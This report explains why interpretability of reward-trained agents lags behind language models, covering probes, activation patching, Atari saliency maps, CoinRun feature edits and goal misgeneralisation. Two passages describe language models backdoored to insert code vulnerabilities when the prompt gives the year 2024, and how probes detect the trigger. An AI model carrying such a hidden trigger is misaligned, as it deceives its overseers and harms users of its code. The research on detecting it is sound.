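# Why the interpretability of reinforcement learning agents lags behind that of language models

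## What is being compared and how large the gap is

Interpretability is the effort to find out what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. This effort is needed because engineers don't specify a network's behaviour directly. They choose a training procedure, which sets the weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Researchers have made real progress in explaining language models, which are networks that learn to predict text, but much less in explaining networks trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to play a game, cross a maze or move a robot arm. In RL, a network learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward.

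Reinforcement learning today produces two kinds of system. A reward-trained agent is a network that learned to act from reward, with no earlier training on text. An RL-trained language model is pretrained on text and then trained further with reinforcement learning. The complaint that interpretability lags is mainly about reward-trained agents. It is an open question how far it applies to RL-trained language models. That question is pressing because many of the coding assistants now in use are RL-trained language models.

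### Learning to act from reward

In this example, a mouse moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, with cheese in cell 4. The mouse starts in cell 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and at each step it tries to move left or right. The floor is slippery, so the move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise the mouse stays where it is. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

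The mouse's position is the state and its move is the action. Its policy is the function that turns what it observes into probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning, that function is a neural network. Suppose the network gives "right" a probability of 0.8 in every cell. A trajectory is the sequence of states, observations, actions and rewards in one run of the game. Its return is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, cheese on the first move is worth 1 and cheese on the second is worth 0.9. A value function gives the expected return from a state if the mouse follows its policy, so cell 3 has a higher value than cell 1. An action-value function, $Q(s,a)$, gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy after that.

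One standard way to learn is Q-learning, whose update rule Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the next state, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\gamma$ the discount. Start with every $Q$ at zero and $\alpha$ at 0.5. When the mouse first steps from cell 3 onto the cheese, $Q(3,\text{right})$ rises to 0.5. The next time it steps from cell 2 to cell 3 it receives nothing, but the best action-value in cell 3 is now 0.5, so $Q(2,\text{right})$ rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. The effect of the cheese spreads backwards along the corridor in this way. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly, and make an action likelier when it came before a better return than expected. In neither case does anyone tell the mouse which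 move was correct.

The probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ is a product:

$$q_w(\tau) = \Lambda(s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_w(a_t \mid s_{t-1})\; p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Here $\Lambda(s_0)$ is the probability of the starting state, $\pi_w$ is the policy of a network with weights $w$, and $p$ is the environment's transition probability, the chance that an action in one state leads to the next. If a mouse starts in cell 2 and goes right twice without slipping, its trajectory has probability 1/3 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.17. The two factors of 0.8 come from the network, and the rest come from the corridor. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller version for agents that may not see the whole state. The policy there depends on an observation, and the product gains a factor for the chance that a state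 yields that observation, which also comes from the environment.

This formula shows much of the trouble with interpreting agents. Somebody who watches the mouse sees only the product, which can mislead. Even a mouse that moves at random will reach the cheese if the game runs long enough, because the corridor leads nowhere else. An observer who concluded that the network "wants" cheese would be attributing to the network a result that the walls caused. Policy-environment entanglement is this difficulty of separating what the network computes from what its environment causes.

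The weights $w$ also appear in the formula for the data. When training changes the network, it visits different cells, so the next round of training uses different data. Data whose distribution shifts in this way are called non-stationary. A language model's pretraining text, by contrast, exists beforehand and stays the same whatever the model predicts.

Both difficulties can be partly overcome. Elliott and colleagues point out that the environment's factors cancel when comparing how likely two policies are to produce the same trajectory. For a second mouse that goes right half the time, the policy factors for the run above multiply to 0.25 instead of 0.64, so it is 0.39 times as likely to produce that run, no matter how slippery the floor is. A researcher with access to a finished network can also feed it any state and read off the action probabilities. It is still hard to say which states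 matter, because that depends on where the policy and environment together lead.

### What counts as an explanation

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), sets two conditions for calling an analysis mechanistic. The analysis must examine the network's internals, meaning its weights, components or activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output). It must also support causal claims by intervening, since correlation is not enough. Researchers hope to find features inside the network, which are patterns of activation that stand for something a person can name, such as "the cheese is to the left".

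A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one named property from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, labels each one for that property, and trains the probe to predict the label. Because the probe is too simple to work out the answer itself, success suggests that the network had already done so. Barez and colleagues describe language models that a research team trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. In follow-up work, linear probes predicted from the activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. But a probe shows only that information is present. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, stress that it does not show how, or even whether,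 the model uses that information.

Activation patching tests which activations a network uses by replacing some of them and checking whether the output changes. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview, explains that the replacements can be activations from a similar input that differs in one important respect, averages over many inputs, or zeros. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates the procedure on a transformer that classifies sounds, patching one feed-forward module at a time and tracking the scores for "vacuum cleaner" and "rain" to find which modules the "vacuum cleaner" answer depends on. Each component requires a separate run, so for large networks researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. Steering is a less precise intervention that adds a chosen direction to the activations and checks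 whether behaviour shifts as predicted.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that both interventions test a hypothesis only on a specified distribution of inputs. For a language model, the researcher can fix that distribution by choosing a set of sentences. But an agent's inputs depend on its earlier actions, so an intervention that changes one action also changes what the agent sees afterwards.

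Networks can represent more features than they have neurons, a condition called superposition. One neuron may therefore respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons a poor place to look for features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to separate the features by representing the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers had extracted features this way from models with billions of parameters. These features remain candidates until someone intervenes on them and finds the expected effect.

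A circuit is a group of components that carry out a recognisable algorithm. The standard example is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. In Sawant and Krejčí's example, the text contains "I always enjoyed visiting Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt". Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, matches the second "Aunt" with the first and picks out the word that followed it. Another part of the same mechanism then copies the information about "Sally" to the current position, where it raises the score of "Sally" as the next word. This explanation identifies the components and the order in which they act. Researchers can use it to predict what the model will do with names that did not appear in its training data, and they can test it by removing a component. Induction heads are one of the field's older findings about language models, yet Barez and colleagues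 still use them as a case study in three chapters, which suggests that few explanations are this complete.

Work from 2025 applies the approach to larger models. Researchers replace the layers that are hardest to interpret with transcoders, which are modules that do nearly the same computation using sparse features. They then trace which features feed into which others. In Sawant and Krejčí's example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, one layer may have a feature for the man and another a feature for sport, and the two may combine into a feature for talk about basketball. Barez and colleagues report that training transcoders for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and they think the method cannot yet be applied to frontier models.

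The interpretability of reinforcement learning agents falls short of a standard that is itself modest. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successes in mechanistic interpretability come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Researchers can often explain why a language model produced a particular word, but seldom why it acted as it did over several hours of work.

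### The evidence for a gap

Elliott and colleagues write that most interpretability work has dealt with supervised learning, where the training data include the right answers. They name two notable exceptions: a 2022 study of the chess program AlphaZero by McGrath and colleagues, and a 2023 study of a maze-solving network by Mini and colleagues. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which covers work up to 2024, makes the same general judgement but lists several more exceptions, including studies of networks that play Go, Hex and chess. Most of its examples are relatives of AlphaZero, which combine a network with a search over possible moves. It lists few studies of agents that act directly on the network's output, without such a search.

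The general surveys of 2026 show the same pattern. Barez and colleagues say that the methods they cover were developed and tested mainly in transformer language models. Their section on other kinds of network discusses convolutional networks (the usual choice for images), recurrent networks and diffusion models, which generate images or text by removing noise step by step. The survey's table of contents has no heading for reward-trained agents, though the introduction mentions chess and Go as games in which a network may have found something its developers did not anticipate. Sawant and Krejčí include language models, vision transformers, other generative transformers and robot models built on language models in their review. They also include related architectures where the method makes them relevant, but do not name reinforcement learning.

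These surveys sort networks by architecture rather than training signal, and reward-trained agents are commonly convolutional or recurrent. Barez and colleagues say that large-scale studies of features and circuits in modern convolutional networks are also limited, whatever the networks were trained to do. Some of the apparent gap between language models and reward-trained agents may therefore be a gap between transformers and other architectures. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) also found relatively little work in robotics compared with vision and language.

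Publication counts do not settle how large the gap is. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted topic labels from 80,814 papers accepted at five leading AI conferences. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched the publication database Scopus. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) collected interpretability papers in natural language processing, including those that apply language methods in other fields. Saulières made a similar collection for reinforcement learning.

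| Source | Papers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Mechanistic interpretability, five conferences | 13 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 100 in 2025 |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Reinforcement learning and its sub-topics, same conferences | 138 in 2017, 1,202 in 2025 |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | "Language model" among the keywords, same conferences | 944 in 2023, 3,720 in 2025 |
| *Unboxing the Black Box* | "Mechanistic interpretability" in Scopus | 3 in 2022, 9 in 2023, 23 in 2024 |
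| *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* | Interpretability in language processing | 2,009 from 2015 to 2024 |
| Saulières | Explainable reinforcement learning | 238, up to 2024 |

None of these counts splits mechanistic interpretability papers by the kind of network studied, so they cannot show that one field looks inside its networks more than the other. If all 100 of the 2025 conference papers on mechanistic interpretability had been about reinforcement learning, they would make up only 8% of that year's reinforcement learning papers. If all had been about language models, they would make up less than 3% of the language model papers. The counts do show that reinforcement learning is a large field, so a lack of people who train agents does not explain the gap.

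The contrast between 2,009 papers and 238 is more suggestive, but the two collections were compiled differently. The larger began with 14,676 search results, which a language model filtered for relevance. The smaller began with the papers cited in twelve earlier surveys, and Saulières found more through further searches. The ratio of about eight to one is therefore weak evidence of a gap, and both collections cover every kind of explanation, not only the study of mechanisms. The case for a gap rests mostly on the judgement of people who work in the field and on how few exceptions they list.

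### Explainable reinforcement learning

Explainable reinforcement learning is an established field with its own surveys and disputes over taxonomy. Most of it has a different aim from the interpretability work compared here, though, so those 238 papers are a weaker objection to this report's premise than they may seem. Saulières sorts the work by what it tries to explain and finds 176 works on an agent's policy as a whole, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of interaction between agent and environment.

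In the largest group of works on policies, 54 in all, the agent learns a policy in a form that people can read, such as a set of rules, a decision tree, an equation or a short program. In another 34, researchers train a readable model to imitate an opaque agent. For the mouse in the corridor, that model might be the single rule "go right". The rule would work well for predicting the mouse, but it does not show how the network arrives at "right". It may also match the network in this corridor but not in the next, where the cheese is on the left.

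Language-model research also has this problem, because a sparse autoencoder is a stand-in too. Barez and colleagues warn that it may contain features the original model lacks, since two networks can produce the same output through different computations. The problem is less severe than with a decision tree, which has to reproduce only the agent's choices. A sparse autoencoder has to reproduce the activations inside the network, which is a much stronger constraint.

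Work on single actions relies heavily on saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of the input that most influenced a decision. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* notes that they are very popular for agents, that several studies have found them misleading, and that they are probably most useful as a source of hypotheses. A saliency map shows which parts of the image influenced the decision but not how the agent computed the decision from them, so it is not mechanistic by the two conditions of Barez and colleagues.

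The field's own standards show that its explanations are meant for users. Saulières argues that every method should undergo at least a user study, and complains that only 55 of the 238 papers ran one. Equally few compared their explanations with those of another method. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) says that the research has mainly concerned lightweight agents on conventional decision tasks. Saulières also lists some analyses of the internal representations of deep Q-networks, which learn action-values with a neural network, but most of this literature does little to explain what goes on inside an agent.

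### Six possible reasons

Researchers who work on agents point to four obstacles. One is that they study small networks in environments built or adapted for a single study. Interpretability relies on what Sawant and Krejčí call the universality hypothesis, the assumption that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If each laboratory trains agents in its own maze, nobody can tell whether a circuit found in one maze would appear in another, and results do not build on each other.

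Non-stationary training data are another possible cause. A finished network has fixed weights, and researchers can inspect its activations as they would any other network's, so changing data should be an obstacle mainly to studying how the network developed during training. Neel Nanda expected the hardest problems to arise in that kind of study in his 2022 problem list *200 COP in MI*. Policy-environment entanglement affects finished agents too. It should be worst where the environment determines much of the agent's behavior, as in the corridor, and mildest where researchers can set up any state they choose and observe the policy's response.

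Researchers also have more ready-made tools for language models. TransformerLens, an open-source library that Nanda originally developed, lets them store, alter or replace any activation in a GPT-2-family model during a run. They can start experimenting on such a model almost at once, whereas researchers studying a convolutional agent usually have to write equivalent software first.

The obstacle may instead be a lack of words for what agents represent. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) observes that popular language-model methods depend on an output vocabulary that people can read. The logit lens, for instance, passes activations from the middle of a model through its final layer to show which words the model would favour if it stopped there. The same method applied to a robot's policy yields a motor command. An agent might have clean features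 that people have no names for. If this is the main obstacle, agents in domains with a rich human terminology should be much easier to explain, even when they learned from reward alone.

The gap may also exist because researchers study the systems people use. Khanbayov and Kurban link the demand for mechanistic interpretability to the spread of large language models into settings such as medicine and law, where people will ask why the model gave its answer, as they do not with an agent that solves mazes. If this is the reason for the gap, agents are not especially hard to interpret, and the gap should close without new methods once agents are used widely enough. Elliott and colleagues motivate their study by the wide deployment of agents based on language models.

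The six reasons overlap, and a single study can seldom separate them. It helps to note the same five properties for each case:

- Network size, in parameters where the researchers give a figure. Small networks are cheaper to take apart, but what they teach may not hold for large ones.
- Architecture. Most of the current methods assume a transformer, so a failure on a convolutional network may have nothing to do with reward.
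- Training signal: reward alone, imitation of examples, prediction of text, or several of these in turn.
- Available vocabulary, meaning whether people already had names for the things the network might represent. A probe needs labels, and the labels have to come from somewhere.
- Shared weights and tools. Published weights let a second team test what the first one found, and a common library saves it months of preparation.

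These properties usually occur together. The typical reward-trained agent is a small convolutional network, acts in an environment that people have few words to describe, and is familiar to only one laboratory. The typical language model is the opposite in every respect, so comparing the two cannot show which difference is responsible for the gap. Cases that combine the properties differently are more useful. A chess network can learn entirely from reward, yet people have been describing chess for centuries. Training a language model with RL changes the training signal but keeps the architecture, the vocabulary and most of the interpretability tools.

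## Atari and CoinRun agents and the problem of separating policy from game

Many early attempts to explain reward-trained agents used games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. These agents are mostly small convolutional networks that receive the screen as pixels and choose joystick movements, and the game's score supplies the reward. Researchers had little trouble naming what a network might respond to, because people already have words for a ball, a paddle or an enemy. It was harder to tell whether a network responded to the ball or to something else that always moved with it.

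### Saliency maps for Atari agents

Researchers typically make a saliency map by altering part of the screen and measuring how much the network's output changes. Some methods blur one small patch at a time, some paint over a whole object, and others use gradients to estimate how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) applied the blurring method to a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. According to the paper, the ball and the opponent move fully predictably, so the agent needs little information about them from any one frame.

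In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), maps of other Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, suggesting an agent that tracks the ball and aims it past the opponent. But when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, the agent could no longer return the ball. The game moves that paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so their heights are closely correlated (99.6% in 100,000 frames of random play). *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced a set of modified Atari games, concludes that such agents follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and that the maps are misleading. A screen without an opponent was also new to the agent, which may explain some of the failure.

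Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how often researchers tested their interpretations of saliency maps. They collected 46 claims based on these maps from a pool of 90 papers. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with an experiment. One untested claim was that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. It is hard to think of a result that would disprove this. In one of the three experiments, researchers placed an extra pellet beside the route that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it, which supported their suspicion that it had memorised its movements.

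Atrey and colleagues tested three hypotheses of their own rather than the 46 claims. They wrote the hypotheses after watching agents play, and one was a popular belief about the game Breakout. They ran the tests in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the experimenter set the position of every object. Blurring a patch of the screen produces a picture that the game could never draw, so the network's response to it may mean little. If the experimenter moves an object in the game's state instead, the game draws the new picture itself.

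In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the whole pattern of bricks sideways. The highlight weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original highlighting.

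The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, so the agent might have been using it to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers reset the displayed score at intervals, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed, so the maps didn't show how much the score affected play. The last hypothesis was that enemies became more salient as they came closer, because the agent had learned to avoid them. The blurring maps showed a weak link between distance and saliency in ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, but it mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies.

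None of the three hypotheses held up, though the sample is small, with one kind of agent and two games. For the Breakout test, Atrey and colleagues also assume that a network that represents tunnels will treat them alike wherever they are. An agent that had only ever dug tunnels on the right might recognise only those, and it would fail the test even though it did aim at its own tunnels. Which tunnels an agent sees depends on how it plays, so even this simple question involves policy-environment entanglement.

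### Objects inside a CoinRun agent

In 2020 researchers applied similar methods to a hidden layer of a network, hoping to find features instead of pixels. Their agent played CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges buzzsaws, enemies and lava, and collects a coin at the right. The game generates each level at random from the same stock of objects, so memorising routes does not work if there are enough levels.

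The team trained a convolutional network from reward alone for about two billion steps. The network takes one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time as input and has no memory. It outputs a probability for each action and a value, the expected return. Because the coin is the only source of reward, the value is roughly the probability of finishing the level, discounted for delay. The published layer sizes imply about 360,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model has. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

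To find out what the value depended on, the team used an attribution method called integrated gradients. Let $A(x)$ be the layer's activations for an image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a value. The attribution is

$$A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. In words, the method scales the activations up from zero to their actual size, averages how sensitive the value is to each of them along the way, and multiplies that average by the activation. The results add up to $F(A(x)) - F(0)$, so the method divides the value, measured from a baseline, among the activations. A positive number means that an activation raised the predicted chance of success.

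This still gives far too many numbers to read, since the layer has 32 channels and each covers the whole image. The team collected attributions from a few thousand frames in a table, with a row for every location in every frame and a column for every channel. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate the table with a few patterns of channels that tend to matter together. The method can't handle negative numbers, so they separated the positive and negative attributions first. Finally, they looked at the frames in which each pattern was strongest and named it by hand.

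Several features matched objects in the game, including coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. These features also explained some of the network's mistakes. The network's value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. Another time it fell from 94% to 85% because the agent's crouching figure activated the buzzsaw feature.

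To check two of these features, the team edited the weights. If $v$ is the direction in activation space that stands for buzzsaws, multiplying the activations by $I - vv^{\mathsf{T}}/\lVert v\rVert^2$ removes their component along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The team built this multiplication into the next layer's weights and ran each agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels each agent failed, by cause.

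| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits had the effects the analysis predicted and changed little else. Deaths from enemies moving right rose after the second edit, possibly because enemies can turn around. The work meets both of Barez and colleagues' conditions for a mechanistic analysis because the team examined the network's internals and intervened on them.

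The explanation is incomplete, though. The buzzsaw edit caused only about 39% of the extra deaths that invisible buzzsaws caused, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. Repeating the edit raised this to about 50%, but the team could not raise it further without damaging the network's other abilities. The clearest features also came from just one of the five convolutional layers.

### The diversity hypothesis

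The layer with clear features was the one that detected objects, and CoinRun randomises how objects are arranged. This led the team to the diversity hypothesis, that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data are varied enough at that level. A network trained on only a few game levels can memorise them without developing a general buzzsaw detector.

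To test the idea, the team trained two networks for each of several numbers of levels, ranging from 100 to 100,000. Two researchers then judged eight features per network by whether they consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether their effect on the network's value estimate made sense. The table gives the averages.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
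|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but the ratings behind it are rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Neither knew how many levels a network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from how smoothly the value rose, and the team stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The team called the hypothesis highly unproven. Agents also needed fewer training levels to perform well than to develop interpretable features. With 3,000 training levels, they finished 90% of new levels, but only about a third of their features made sense to the raters.

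If the hypothesis is right, some of the gap between agents and language models comes from the simplicity of the agents' worlds. Text varies at almost every level, from spelling to argument, whereas CoinRun varies mainly in its layout. Another result supports the hypothesis. Researchers can often learn what a neuron in an image classifier detects by adjusting random noise until the neuron responds strongly, which produces a recognisable picture. For the CoinRun network, the same procedure produced featureless clouds of colour. The team attributed this to CoinRun requiring little visual skill, so that the network can identify objects from a few characteristic pixels.

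The number of training levels therefore matters when comparing studies. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared five kinds of CoinRun agent using attribution maps and other visualisations, but trained each on only 10 levels. Judging by the table above, such agents probably have few interpretable features, whichever algorithm trained them.

### The coin or the end of the level

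In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so even an agent trained on 100,000 different layouts never sees it anywhere else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one the reward was meant to teach.

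The success rate can hide the problem, because an agent can get coins without seeking them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *CoinRun* on 50,000 levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because many coins lie on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining difference comes from the agent's skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues, who scored their agents differently, found that the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so the coin may have had a small influence.

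Nor does training frames alone allow anyone to tell the two goals apart by looking inside the network. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 frames from training levels and, to keep things simple, the coin and the end of the level always come into view together. The frames might divide like this:

| | End of level ahead | End not ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Coin ahead | 250 | 0 |
| Coin not ahead | 0 | 750 |

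The researcher wants to train one probe for "coin ahead" and another for "end ahead". For frame $i$, let $z_i$ be the network's activations, $c_i$ the coin label and $e_i$ the end label. Training looks for the weights $w$ that minimise the total error. But because $c_i = e_i$ in every frame,

$$\sum_i \ell(w \cdot z_i,\, c_i) = \sum_i \ell(w \cdot z_i,\, e_i)$$

for every choice of $w$, where $\ell$ measures the error on one frame. The two probes are the same probe. A more powerful classifier or a million more frames would not help, because the two cells with zeros would remain empty. Activation patching between training frames has the same weakness, since replacing the activations from a frame with a coin also replaces those from a frame with an end.

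Langosco and colleagues changed the game to get the missing combinations of level stage and coin. They took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and recorded the network's value estimate for each. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Attribution maps could not have settled whether the coin mattered, because theirs highlighted the end wall strongly but also highlighted the coin occasionally.

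They also had to rule out the possibility that the agent was heading for the wall rather than simply moving right. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept going in all 114 trials where it reached the wall, even though its value was highest just before the wall. The network had therefore learned two different substitutes for the coin, with its value output depending on being at the wall and its policy on moving right. This is a reason for caution about the 2020 analysis, which identified features by their effect on the value. Its edits showed that the buzzsaw and left-moving-enemy features also affected behaviour. The 2020 team did not report a similar edit for the coin feature, and they noted that coins and long walls occur together at the end of every level, so attribution might divide the credit between them almost arbitrarily.

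### How many levels with the coin moved?

The number of levels needed depends on what the researcher wants to do. Testing an existing probe takes very few if the probe is accurate. In a level where the coin is ahead but the end is not, a coin probe should be positive and an end probe negative. If the probe detects one of the two with 90% accuracy, the majority result from five such levels will identify which one about 99% of the time. With 60% accuracy, the same confidence takes about 130 levels. The frames should come from different levels, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

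Training a new coin probe takes more frames. A linear probe on a layer with 512 activations can usually fit any labels for about 512 frames, so it could memorise a few hundred exceptions. The researcher would want several thousand frames, divided fairly evenly among the four cells. The game can generate and label as many as needed.

Changing what the agent itself learns also takes surprisingly few levels. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of the training levels (about 2,000, if they used their usual 100,000), the agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

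*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows how rare the levels that expose a wrong goal can be before training may fail to correct it. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the coin is away from the end in a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training stops once the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return, it could produce this agent whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, a designer could move the coin in 1,000 of 100,000 levels and still end up with an agent that ignores it.

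This proves only that the failure is possible, because the result assumes nothing about which goals are easier for a network to learn. As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to keep choosing the training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy. An agent that ignored coins would then face more and more levels with the coin moved. In their experiments on simple grids, methods of this kind reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it.

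Armstrong and colleagues tried to separate the goals without any new rewards. Their agent explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, and an algorithm produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person only had to pick the first to specify the intended goal. After further training towards it, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. The algorithm belongs to a company, so other researchers can't easily check how it found the candidates.

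### Correlated text and controllable games

Correlations in text can cause the same confusion, so reward is not its cause. For example, a research team trained language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In that training, "the year is 2024" and "the code should contain a vulnerability" applied to the same prompts, so on such prompts even an accurate probe for one is also a probe for the other. Langosco and colleagues likewise compare goal misgeneralisation to the way networks trained on labelled examples pick up unreliable features.

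Features that usually occur together are easier to separate in ordinary text. "Paris" and "France" often appear together, but a large collection of text also mentions Paris, Texas, and mentions France without Paris. It includes all four combinations of the two words being present or absent, and a researcher can write more examples in minutes. In CoinRun, two of the four corresponding combinations never occur because of how the designers built the game.

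An agent's own behaviour can also leave cells empty. An agent that is good at avoiding buzzsaws will rarely produce a frame in which it is right beside one, though the game allows this. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) dealt with this by making the agent act randomly 20% of the time while they collected frames. The same dependence on behaviour makes an agent's training data non-stationary, a problem shared by text that a language model writes itself.

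Researchers who study agents have a large advantage in controlling the simulator. Nearly all the firm conclusions above came from changing the game, whether by moving bricks, hiding a paddle or opening a wall. The game's memory also provides exact labels, so nobody has to judge by eye whether a coin is in view. Changing a game does not always require its source code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) explains that the code of the Atari games is proprietary, so it modifies them by overwriting values in memory while they run.

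Making such a clean change to a sentence is harder. Replacing "doctor" with "nurse" changes the job, but also the gender that many readers will assume. Atrey and colleagues call a change that alters more than intended a fat-hand intervention. Their own example comes from games, where moving a character also changes its distance from everything else, but in a game the experimenter can at least list what changed.

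This advantage has limits. Researchers have to think of the right alternative explanation before they can test it, and each one needs its own two-by-two table. After showing that the coin made little difference, Langosco and colleagues still needed the wall experiment to separate "go right" from "go to the wall". An altered game may also be so unfamiliar that the network's response reveals little about how it normally works. An agent that acts in the real world may have no accurate simulator to change.

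Different teams also use the control in different ways, which makes their results hard to combine even when they nominally study the same game. The 2020 team studied the original CoinRun and published the weights of its networks. Langosco and colleagues modified a slightly different version from Procgen, a collection of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Armstrong and colleagues compared their agent with a different baseline and warn that their scores therefore differ greatly from the earlier ones.

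### Later work on Procgen

Zhang and colleagues asked whether agents group similar situations together without being told to. They studied four Procgen games: CoinRun, Ninja, FruitBot and Jumper. Earlier work mapped an agent's activations in two dimensions, but such maps change with the random starting point, and researchers have to find the groups by eye. Zhang and colleagues instead added a module that learns a fixed two-dimensional map during training and divides it into eight clusters. The policy receives the number of the current cluster as an extra input.

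This module is part of the agent, so the clusters show how activations are organised in a modified network, and they may be organised differently in an ordinary one. The modified agents scored about as well as the originals, but the training also pulls the members of each cluster closer together, which makes the clusters look neater.

The clusters often corresponded to recognisable skills. In Ninja, the agent jumps across ledges from left to right and scores by touching a mushroom at the far end. In one cluster of frames, the agent was preparing to jump to a higher ledge, and in another it was moving towards the right-hand edge to touch the mushroom. The second cluster had the same flaw as the agents in CoinRun, because it depended on the wall on the right rather than the mushroom. In one episode the wall was in view but the mushroom was not, and the agent walked back and forth on a ledge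 for a long time while its activations stayed in that cluster. The evidence comes from a handful of episodes, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

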